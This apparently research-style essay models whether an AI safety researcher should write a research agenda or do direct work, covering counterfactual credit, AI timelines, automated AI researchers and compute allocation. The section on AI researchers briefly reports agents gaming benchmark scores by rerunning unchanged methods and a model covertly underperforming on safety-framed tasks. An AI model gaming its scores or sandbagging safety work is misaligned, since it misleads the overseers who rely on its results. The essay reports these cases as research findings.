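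The objection Christiano himself finds most compelling is about how people used the extra time. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked at a smaller scale. Advancing an agenda adds years at its beginning, when the tools it needs may not exist yet, so g for those years can be much lower than the agenda's later average.

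### Replacements in direct work

We should also ask whether others would do the direct work anyway. If our researcher does not join the existing project, it may hire somebody nearly as good. If we reduce the agenda's value because others might create it, but count all her direct work as lost when she writes it, we bias the comparison towards direct work.

However, the cost is usually more than the difference between her and her replacement, because the replacement has to come from somewhere. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay on the EA Forum, follows the effects along a chain of employers. When the best candidate takes a job, the second-best is free to work elsewhere, which in turn frees somebody else. Suppose three safety projects each have one post, and a year's output depends on who fills it:

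| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes post A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| She writes the agenda, and post C stays empty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 |
| She writes the agenda, and someone from outside the field fills post C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

In post A she is only 0.1 better than her replacement. But without her, the three projects together lose 0.7 a year if the last post stays empty, and 0.3 if an outsider fills it. For two years of her time, k is therefore 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 2.

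One commenter on the essay argues that a research assistant or programmer has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. On this view, saving colleagues' time counts only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or the other candidates would not have taken the initiative to automate colleagues' work. The argument is right if the other candidate then finds no useful work, as can happen when the field is short of posts. But if the field is short of people, the other candidate can fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and the person hired then has as large an impact as if she had filled that post herself.

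Junior staff are currently easy to replace in technical AI safety, so the chain for a junior post probably ends with an outsider, and k is small. For researchers who can supervise others, k is close to their full output. Unfortunately, these researchers are also the most likely to write a good agenda.

Small differences in skill can also have large effects. In the essay's example, a donor gives $1 million after talking to one fundraiser but would have given nothing after talking to a slightly worse one. Similarly, a project may depend on a single experiment that only one of the two candidates would have thought of.

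Some jobs have no obvious second candidate because one person invented them. A civil servant who commented on the essay thought the most impactful post would be one they created for themselves, in an area where they had long worked. Writing an agenda is similar, since no employer is advertising for someone to do it. This is a reason to expect less replacement than in an advertised job, but only where λ is low.

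### Shared credit

Many people find it suspicious that counterfactual value can add up to more than the total. In the debate over RLHF, a commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the company's whole value, so together they seem to have achieved twice what the company did. Christiano had made the opposite complaint, that crediting every cause of AI investment this generously would explain far more variation than there was.

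The Shapley value divides a total among participants so that their shares add up to that total. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the company is worth 100, the founder who joins first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each founder is second in half of the orders, so each gets 50.

The two measures also differ when people are replaceable. If two researchers would each have written the same agenda, worth 100, at the same time, neither has any counterfactual impact, because the other would have done the work. The Shapley value again gives each of them 50, because it averages over the two orders in which they could be counted, and whoever is counted first adds the full 100.

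The calculation is nearly as simple for an agenda that needs an author, a funder and researchers. Suppose that each of thirty researchers adds one researcher-year, but only if both the author and the funder take part. Each researcher-year then requires the author, the funder and one researcher, so each of the three gets a third of it. In total, the author and the funder get 10 researcher-years each, and each researcher gets a third of a researcher-year. The author and the funder each have a counterfactual impact of 30 researcher-years.

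Anyone deciding what to do should use counterfactual value. Suppose one founder has already committed to the company and can do nothing else, while the second could produce 60 elsewhere. The two produce a total of 100 if she joins and 60 if she doesn't, so she should join. But comparing her Shapley share of 50 with the 60 she could produce elsewhere would lead her to stay away. Likewise, our researcher should compare the full 30 researcher-years with what she gives up, as long as the funder and the thirty researchers would otherwise do nothing useful for safety.

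Suppose both founders are still free and each could produce 60 elsewhere. They would produce 120 apart and 100 together. Each might reason that joining is worth 100 because the other will join, and both would then choose the worse arrangement. They can avoid this mistake by comparing what the pair would achieve in each case. This is still a counterfactual comparison, but it treats the two as making one decision. The term g in the inequality similarly subtracts what the researchers would have achieved elsewhere. A funder choosing between several agendas needs to make a similar subtraction for the money.

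Shapley values are better suited to praise and rewards. Two founders cannot each receive 100 from a prize of 100, and paying nothing to two authors who reached the same result independently would discourage both from trying again. Shapley values also prevent double counting when organisations report their achievements. If the author's employer and the funder each claim all 30 researcher-years, a donor who adds up their reports will believe the agenda produced 60.

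Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, doubts that anyone can sensibly divide credit for a result, because it depends on everyone who made an action possible, influenced the person who took it or acted on it later. The inventors of the polio vaccine, for example, saved lives only because governments distributed it and people agreed to take it. Weiler also worries that giving individuals enormous scores makes a few people arrogant and discourages everybody else. Later edits soften some of the essay's conclusions, and Weiler accepts that comparing two specific actions, with everything else roughly equal, may still be useful. Choosing between a job and an agenda is such a comparison, and it does not require dividing the credit afterwards.

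## How deadlines and AI researchers change the value of an agenda

Research on a catastrophic risk is useful only if it comes before the deadline. An agenda usually produces results later than direct work, so a near deadline favours direct work. A distant deadline can favour the agenda, partly because people understand a risk better as it approaches and can then aim direct work more accurately. In AI safety, the systems that may bring the deadline closer can also do some of the research.

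### Early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one main reason to put off research on a specific risk, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the largest risk, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In that case, she would have achieved more by waiting until she had a better idea of what to work on.

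Ord describes four effects that count against this. Course setting means working out which direction a field should take, and a correction does more good the sooner it comes. Self-improvement, such as earning a degree or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits for longer if done early. Growth, for instance through investment or recruitment, increases the labour available later. Serial depth is the number of research stages that must happen in sequence, just as each storey of a skyscraper must wait for the one below. Ord is least sure of serial depth, because the business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most.

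Ord thinks it quite plausible that research on specific risks has less than a tenth of the expected value if people do it now instead of later, and that labour spent now on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both factors use the same later research as their baseline, an hour of growth or course setting today is worth more than a hundred hours of direct work today. These estimates are rough and assume a long wait. Ord relied on an expert survey whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. He recommended about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, which for AI ended in 2024, followed by more research on specific risks.

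Writing an agenda is partly growth and partly course setting, but its author is also nearsighted and can't be sure which problem will matter most. Unlike money or political influence, an agenda can't be redirected to whichever problem that turns out to be, so if its author picked the wrong one, the thirty people who join will work on the wrong one too. Ord's factor of ten is therefore too high for an agenda that depends on a detailed guess about future technology.

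Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to do more direct work early. Only people working now can prepare for a risk that arrives in five years, while many others will have the chance to work on one that arrives in fifty. Because returns diminish, a year of work achieves more on a risk that receives less work in total. People should therefore give early arrival dates more weight than their probability alone would justify.

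He compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). Under the logarithmic rule,

value of soon work / value of later work = relative likelihood × relative accuracy × relative crowding

Relative likelihood is the chance of the soon scenario divided by the chance of the later one. Relative accuracy measures how much better people can aim today's work at the soon scenario. Relative crowding is the total work done before a later arrival divided by the total done before a soon one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate all three, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. But the individual estimates varied so much that the product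 ranges from 0.12, using the lowest, to about 150, using the highest.

That calculation assumes that work done now attracts no further work. In a second model, each field grows in proportion to the work already done in it, so 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra 1% has the same benefit whenever the deadline comes. The crowding ratio then depends only on past work, for which the median guess was 3, and the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This makes work aimed at the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that work aimed at a late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more work, which is also the main reason to write an agenda.

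Giving early deadlines extra weight makes a slow agenda somewhat less valuable. Suppose a field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work, adds 1,000 a year, and has a deadline in either 5 or 20 years, with equal probability. Our researcher spends four years writing an agenda that somebody else would have finished in year 8. From year 4 to year 8, thirty people work on it and each add half a researcher-year annually. The agenda adds 15 researcher-years before the early deadline or 60 before the late one. The average of 37.5 is 9.4 times the four researcher-years of direct work she gave up. However, a researcher-year counts for 2.5 times as much if the deadline is early, because the field will have done 10,000 researcher-years by then instead of 25,000. With that adjustment, the agenda is worth 7 times as much as her direct work.

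### A deadline in the formula for T

The formula for the advancement, e^(−λa)/λ, treats every year of the author's lead as useful. Suppose instead that the deadline arrives at a constant rate of h per year, so that the chance it has not arrived by time t is e^(−ht). Her agenda makes a difference at time t only if nobody else has created it and research can still affect the risk. Multiplying the two chances gives

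T = ∫ e^(−λt) × e^(−ht) dt, from t = a to infinity, = e^(−(λ+h)a) / (λ+h)

If she needs two years, λ is 0.2 and h is 0.1, the deadline cuts the agenda's lead, T, by 45%, from about 3.4 years to 1.8. It also reduces her direct work, because it might come before she has finished two years on the existing project. The expected amount she completes is (1 − e^(−2h))/h, or 1.8 years, which is only 9% less.

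| h | Median time to the deadline | T if λ = 0.2 | T if λ = 0.05 | Expected direct work, out of two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No deadline | 3.4 years | 18.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.045 | 15 years | 2.5 years | 8.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 1.8 years | 4.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

Deadlines shorten the lead of neglected agendas the most. With λ at 0.05, most of the 18-year lead lies in the distant future, and a deadline rate of 0.1 removes nearly three quarters of it. An author who chose a neglected subject to get a high T should therefore check whether those years are likely to come before the deadline. The neglected agenda still has the longer lead in every row of the table.

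The table makes agendas look better than they are because it counts the lead from the day the agenda is ready, when hardly anyone is working on it yet. At the training rate assumed in an earlier example, an agenda that starts with one mentor doesn't reach thirty people until its fifth year, and with a two-year median it has little chance of getting that far.

### Broad timelines

For AI, h depends on when the technology will transform the world. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should not settle on an early or a late date, because so many well-informed people disagree that a narrow range would be overconfident. Most of them also give wide ranges individually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading proponent of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he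 gives a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years.

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

He applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact, including finding a publisher and reaching readers. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects this slow, such as founding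 a research field.

An agenda loses more than the book does, because its benefits arrive over many years. A one in five chance within five years corresponds to an h of about 0.045. At that rate, work in the fifth year keeps 80% of its value and work in the tenth year keeps 64%. In the example with λ at 0.2, T falls by about a quarter, from 3.4 years to 2.5. A constant rate fits Ord's distribution only roughly, since it gives a median of 15 years instead of his 12.

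As with λ, using a single best guess for h makes T look too short. Suppose the researcher thinks h is equally likely to be 0.35 (a median of two years) or 0.02 (a median of 35 years). Her average T is 1.8 years, but using the average rate of 0.185 gives only 1.2. Slow projects get much of their value from the possibility that the deadline is late, and a single middle estimate gives that possibility too little weight.

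One argument for work that pays off within a year or two is that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. Ord accepts this and thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. He also recommends hedging against AI arriving early, when people will be least prepared, though he suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging.

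Short projects are also easier to design for the conditions they will meet. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different core technology and very different public attitudes to regulation, so he thinks people should be less keen on plans tailored to today's world. But someone whose project finishes in 18 months can tailor it to existing models and institutions and expect most of them to still be there. Anthropic's interpretability team made roughly this choice when it shifted to work meant to be useful within 6 to 18 months.

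Finally, the deadline may be nearer than Ord thinks. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the deadline forward quickly, though reaching that threshold is not itself the deadline.

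Even a two-year median does not by itself make direct work the better choice. Suppose the attempt has a one in five chance of success, thirty people would each add half a researcher-year annually, and λ is 0.2. Without a deadline, the agenda is worth about five times as much as the author's direct work. With a two-year median (h = 0.35), it is worth 1.3 times as much, provided that all thirty start on the first day. They won't, so direct work is probably better. With Ord's five-year estimate, the agenda keeps most of its advantage, so the choice can depend on which timeline one accepts.

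### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can now do some of the research, which changes both N and g. They are most useful on problems where anyone can check an answer using a numerical score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of auditing games, which resemble UK AISI's test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. A student or an AI agent can run such a test without supervision.

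The best evidence comes from two studies at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant the result was as good as training on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

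In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing their results with each other. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. A separate program rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

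Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

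Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Excluding the hardware for training the models, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's full eight hours.

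These results raise the maximum N for an agenda with measurable goals. Human researchers need mentors and salaries, and finding enough of either can take years. AI agents can start the day somebody publishes the benchmarks, and computing power is then the main limit on their number. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, while the evidence on hiring shows more trained people than posts. Both can be true if the directions need researchers who can work with little supervision, and AI agents may be able to fill that shortage.

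However, human newcomers may add less. If a recruit spends a year looking for training methods that reduce sycophancy, and agents would have found better ones within days, her g is close to zero. A recruit who builds a good benchmark may have a much higher g than before, because hundreds of agents can use it. Chen and colleagues found that when the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvements did not generalise. It therefore matters a great deal to choose several benchmarks that actually measure the problem, and in their study people made that choice.

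The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran each version only once. They also found no real difference between 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 that had no such guidance. This is evidence that an agenda for agents does not need to suggest methods for each problem, but it does not show that the agents could have done without human ideas, because every run began with the same survey of the literature.

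If a company has a fixed amount of computing power for safety research, assigning AI agents to a new agenda takes them away from other safety work, just as a researcher paid from a fixed budget displaces another. The new agenda then adds only the difference between the value of its work and the value of the work it displaces, unless it leads the company to move computing power into safety research from other uses.

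Some AI labour is also worth less than it appears. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a lucky score. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matching tasks framed as safety research, as Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Someone planning a safety agenda who assumed that the model worked equally well on both could overestimate its contribution.

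Problems without a reliable score are harder to hand over to AI systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then wrongly believe they had made a dangerous model safe and deploy it. In that case, the AI labour on an agenda would have a negative g. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests a partial remedy: having AI systems do a large amount of experimental work first, including work on better ways to evaluate research. Under that plan, an agenda for checking AI-written research would be more urgent than one for producing more of it.

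### Whether AI systems can choose the problems

If AI systems could also choose which problems are worth studying, they could write agendas, and λ would rise. An agenda that would otherwise have gone unwritten for twenty years might appear within months. So the value of writing one now depends partly on how good AI systems are at choosing problems.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Almost all the models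 scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic tasks.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The overall score may also understate how well models would choose between agendas. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, a task closer to choosing between agendas.

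Before discussion, estimated agreement among the human researchers was only 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Some disagreements were substantive, and others came from misreading a proposal. If experts differ this much over a single proposal, a funder should be cautious about anyone's confident estimate of s for a whole agenda.

Research outside AI safety also suggests that models are worse at choosing questions than at studying them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based only on literature up to 2025, with what human researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers,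 who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good ideas that people had missed.

This gap may not last. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses suggesting that AI systems are getting better at directing their own research, with a doubling every three months since late 2025, and that they already outperform the human experts used for comparison. Someone who expects that trend to extend to choosing questions should use a λ that starts low and rises steeply within a year or two. An agenda that takes three months to write could then still be worthwhile, but one that takes three years probably would not be.

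### Adding and multiplying

If AI systems will eventually do most safety research, human work before then may matter very little or a great deal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post, describes two simple views. On the additive view, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. On the multiplicative view, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI systems, so the more they understand, the more useful research they get from the same AI labour.

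Suppose people do 20,000 researcher-years of safety work before the deadline and AI systems do the equivalent of another 980,000. If human and AI work add together, one more human researcher-year is added to a total of one million. If they multiply, 1% more human understanding increases everything the AI systems produce by 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, a human researcher-year is then worth as much as in a field with a total of 20,000, which is fifty times its value if the two add.

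The choice between an agenda and direct work changes less than this suggests. On the additive view, both options add researcher-years to the same very large total, so both lose value in the same proportion. An agenda is worth more if AI systems can also work on it. On the multiplicative view, people must learn the subject before AI systems take over most of the research, so that date acts as an extra deadline. If this deadline arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, on top of an h of 0.1, T falls from 1.8 years to 0.7. Thirty people who start learning soon could still be far more valuable than one.

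One commenter on the post doubts that human supervisors will be the bottleneck for long. He expects the danger of using more powerful AI systems to hold developers back, and recommends work on overseeing those systems, which would help with every research problem. The post's author replies that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to know how much better oversight has reduced it, and that fundamental research is needed first. Another commenter says he gets useful answers from language models only on subjects he almost understands already, because otherwise he can't tell good answers from convincing wrong ones. This supports the multiplicative view, but it is only one person's experience.

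The evidence from Chen and colleagues fits the additive view better, because guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results when the benchmarks were good. The TASTE scores fit the other view better for problems where people have to judge the work. Both views could therefore be right about different agendas, and an author may want to know which one fits hers before she counts on human expertise to keep its value.

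The discussion also suggested prioritizing three kinds of problems before AI systems do most research. The first kind is problems that people must solve to use AI researchers safely. The second is problems that AI will not speed up much, such as conceptual questions and policy. The third is problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones that AI can speed up. Turning a vague problem into one that AI agents can attempt is very close to writing a research agenda. AI agents would be the main users of that agenda, but people would still have to do the difficult early work of deciding what would count as an answer.

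### Computing power for safety research

An agenda for AI researchers is worth little if nobody gives them computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that initially devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to making them safer and 45% to serving customers. The analysis covers a dangerous period of 18 months, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk at every later moment.

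More computing power for safety has to come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research slows progress and gives safety researchers more time, but also delays the benefits of better models to customers. Taking it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged. Gan finds that taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can later use most of the computing power that capability research frees up when it ends. If they cannot, taking at least some from capability research sacrifices less.

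In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The company uses the freed computing power for safety research, devoting more to it early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from assumptions about the risk, most of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan does not present the figures as estimates.

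Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. Half of the initial rate of learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Permanently raising that share from 5% to about 15% makes safety research only about 36% faster. This is the largest constant share that customers could fund within the same budget. An agenda that made the existing research 36% more productive would do as much good without taking anything from customers. That could be a realistic aim if much of today's AI labour goes to poorly chosen problems, but a very ambitious one if the problems are already good.

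Gan recommends giving safety research more computing power relative to customers early in the 18-month period, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. Agents can use that early computing power only on problems that somebody has already stated clearly. An author who needs two years to write an agenda, and starts when the period begins, would finish after it ends.

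## Models that divide effort between growth and direct work

A group that wants to reduce a risk has to divide its effort between working on the risk and growing. Most models of this choice assume that the group grows by recruiting people, so they apply only partly to someone who writes a research agenda.

### Advancing a growing field

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, models a movement whose membership rises for some years and then levels off. A few extra recruits put the movement slightly ahead on its growth curve, so it reaches every later size a little sooner. In effect, it skips a short period at its current size and gains an equally long one at its eventual size. The extra work is therefore

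benefit = (eventual size − current size) × advancement

In his example, a movement has 10,000 members, grows by 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead. The benefit is one day's work by 90,000 people, or about 250 years of work by one person, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. Each recruit is worth 2.5 years if the movement will level off at 20,000, and 2,500 years if it will level off at 10 million.

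The choice between recruiting and direct work can depend entirely on the movement's eventual size. Suppose a year of recruiting has a one in ten chance of bringing in one extra member. That year is worth 2.5 years of direct work if the movement will reach 100,000 members, but only three months if it will stop at 20,000. A recruit adds little to the smaller movement even if she stays for her whole career, because somebody else would soon have filled her place.

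If there is a deadline, the movement's eventual size matters only if it gets there in time. Moving the curve forward by one day gains one day at the size the movement has reached by the deadline, so that size replaces the eventual one in the formula. If the movement in the example follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the value of a recruit is as follows:

| Deadline | Members by then | Value of one recruit |
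|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20,000 | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 46,000 | 9.8 years |
| 10 years | 87,000 | 21 years |
| None | 100,000 | 25 years |

With two years left, the recruit's own work makes up 2 of the 2.7 years, and faster growth adds hardly anything.

A deadline can also change which kind of growth is best. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that is heading for one million. It can attract 300 people at once by being controversial, but doing so permanently puts off 1% of its potential supporters. The 300 recruits advance growth by a month, but the movement levels off with 10,000 fewer members. Twenty years after it levels off, the movement has lost more than twice as much direct work from the controversy as it gained. If the deadline is only five years away, however, the movement gains about 4,200 years of work and loses about 1,400. An agenda of easy problems might involve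 a similar trade-off if it attracts students quickly but puts off senior scientists.

The formula probably overstates the value of most recruitment. Someone who signs up ten people who were already close to joining uses up part of the pool of likely recruits without refilling it, so they advance the movement by less than a day. Cotton-Barratt suggests discounting such recruits by up to a factor of ten. In a rough estimate for the effective altruism movement, which then had about 3,000 members, he reduced the time by which each new member advances the movement from 0.1 days to 0.025. He still valued a new member at about $300,000 of direct work, largely because the movement might become very large. His median guess for its eventual direct work was $3 billion a year, but the mean was about $10 billion. He said the numbers were basically guesses.

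The model also assumes that existing members cause most of the growth. If a new technology or a political event brings people in, an extra member today has much less effect on the movement's later size. In a research agenda, growth depends mainly on people who can supervise others. In the earlier example, an agenda that started with one mentor produced 42 researcher-years of work in four years. With a second mentor from the start and a limit of thirty researchers, it would have produced 72. A junior researcher whom nobody had time to supervise would not have advanced the agenda.

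### Coordination costs

In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out an important consideration. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so a movement that doubles in size may become much less than twice as valuable. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem. The best community might therefore include as many people as possible who are very well placed to help, and few others, because adding others would make it harder for the best-placed people to coordinate. For some problems, this community could be quite small.

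Suppose that each member of a group loses 1% of her working time for every colleague she has to keep up with. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, and thirty people do the work of 21.3. The thirtieth member adds only about 0.4 researcher-years of work per year, because she slows down the other 29, and the fifty-first adds nothing. Coordination alone can therefore limit how many researchers an agenda can usefully employ, even when plenty of problems remain.

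A well-designed agenda can reduce the time researchers spend following each other's work. If the thirty people can work in three groups of ten that do not need to follow one another's work, they do the work of 27.3 people, a gain of six researcher-years annually without recruiting anyone. Counting only the people an agenda attracts would miss this gain. The gain also depends on the problem being divisible. If the three groups later find that their results do not fit together, they may lose more time than they saved.

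### A movement that stops growing

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere 2021), developed with Phil Trammell as mentor, includes money as well as people. A movement uses labour and money to produce direct work or new members. Unspent money earns a return r, and a fixed share of members leaves or dies each year. Labour productivity grows at a rate γ, and η again measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. The discount rate δ combines any preference for earlier benefits with the yearly risk of losing everything, for instance because the movement's values change or a catastrophe happens.

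The main results apply to a patient movement, defined as one for which

δ < r − γη

Such a movement eventually approaches a constant size and a constant split between recruiters and direct workers. The number of people who leave each year grows in proportion to membership, but each additional recruiter brings in fewer people than the last.

Suppose that 5% of members leave each year, and that the number of new members per year is five times the square root of the number of recruiters. If half the members recruit, the movement settles at 5,000 people, because 2,500 recruiters bring in 250 people a year and 250 leave. The other 2,500 members do direct work. If a fifth recruit, the movement settles at 2,000, with 1,600 doing direct work. If four fifths recruit, it settles at 8,000, also with 1,600 doing direct work. In this example, having half the members recruit therefore produces the most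 direct work in the long run. These numbers are invented, and a movement that needed results soon would put fewer people into recruitment.

The constant size depends on Sempere and Trammell's assumption that money is a poor substitute for recruiters, so even a very rich movement cannot buy unlimited growth. In an earlier draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021), the recruitment formula let money replace recruiters more easily, and membership could grow exponentially. Money also behaves differently from labour in the later version. Spending on recruitment and on direct work both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them.

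People worried about advanced AI may not meet the condition for patience. With a 5% return on money, 1% productivity growth and logarithmic returns (η = 1), the condition requires a discount rate δ below 4%. Ord's broad forecast for transformative AI corresponds to a deadline rate of about 4.5% a year, so δ is at least 4.5% for someone who cares only about that risk, and the long-run results do not apply. They would apply if the return on money were high enough, but transformative AI could still arrive before the long run does.

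Sempere also says that the model leaves out research that makes later direct work or recruitment more efficient, and a movement's ability to lower δ by reducing existential risks in the near term. An agenda is an example of such research, and direct work on an urgent risk is a way to lower δ. The model therefore omits the main benefit of each option our researcher is considering.

The example shows roughly how much the missing research could matter. If an agenda made the 2,500 direct workers 1% more productive, it would add 25 researcher-years of work each year. That is more than the average recruit would contribute in a whole career, which would last 20 years if the chance of leaving were 5% a year.

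### Training students or paying researchers

The Center for AI Safety's models from 2023 compare particular programmes instead of whole movements. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the quality-adjusted research year described earlier and estimates each participant's output as

equivalence × ability × ∫ labour × relevance × productivity × discount × retention dt

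The integral runs over 60 years. Equivalence measures other jobs in units of research scientists, with a professor counting as 10 and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. Relevance compares a research topic with adversarial robustness. Retention is the chance that the person is still working in AI.

In the simplest case, $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. With it, they work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Each adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 research years, and the programme produces 58 per $1 million. The full model gave these results:

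| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist, paid for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student, paid for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

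The scientist adds 84 research years in one year because the Center assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It also assumes that the scientist would have done nothing relevant to safety without the money. If the scientist would otherwise have worked on something half as relevant as the funded topic, the benefit would fall by half. Direct work and training therefore have similar estimated benefits here partly because the Center made generous assumptions about both.

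The value of a program depends heavily on when the research happens. At the Center's yearly discount of 20%, a research year eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today. This discount, lower productivity early in a career, and the chance of leaving AI together reduced the value of the undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50 and that of the Atlas Fellowship by a factor of about 70. The student group's value fell by a factor of only about 20, because some of its members were already doctoral students.

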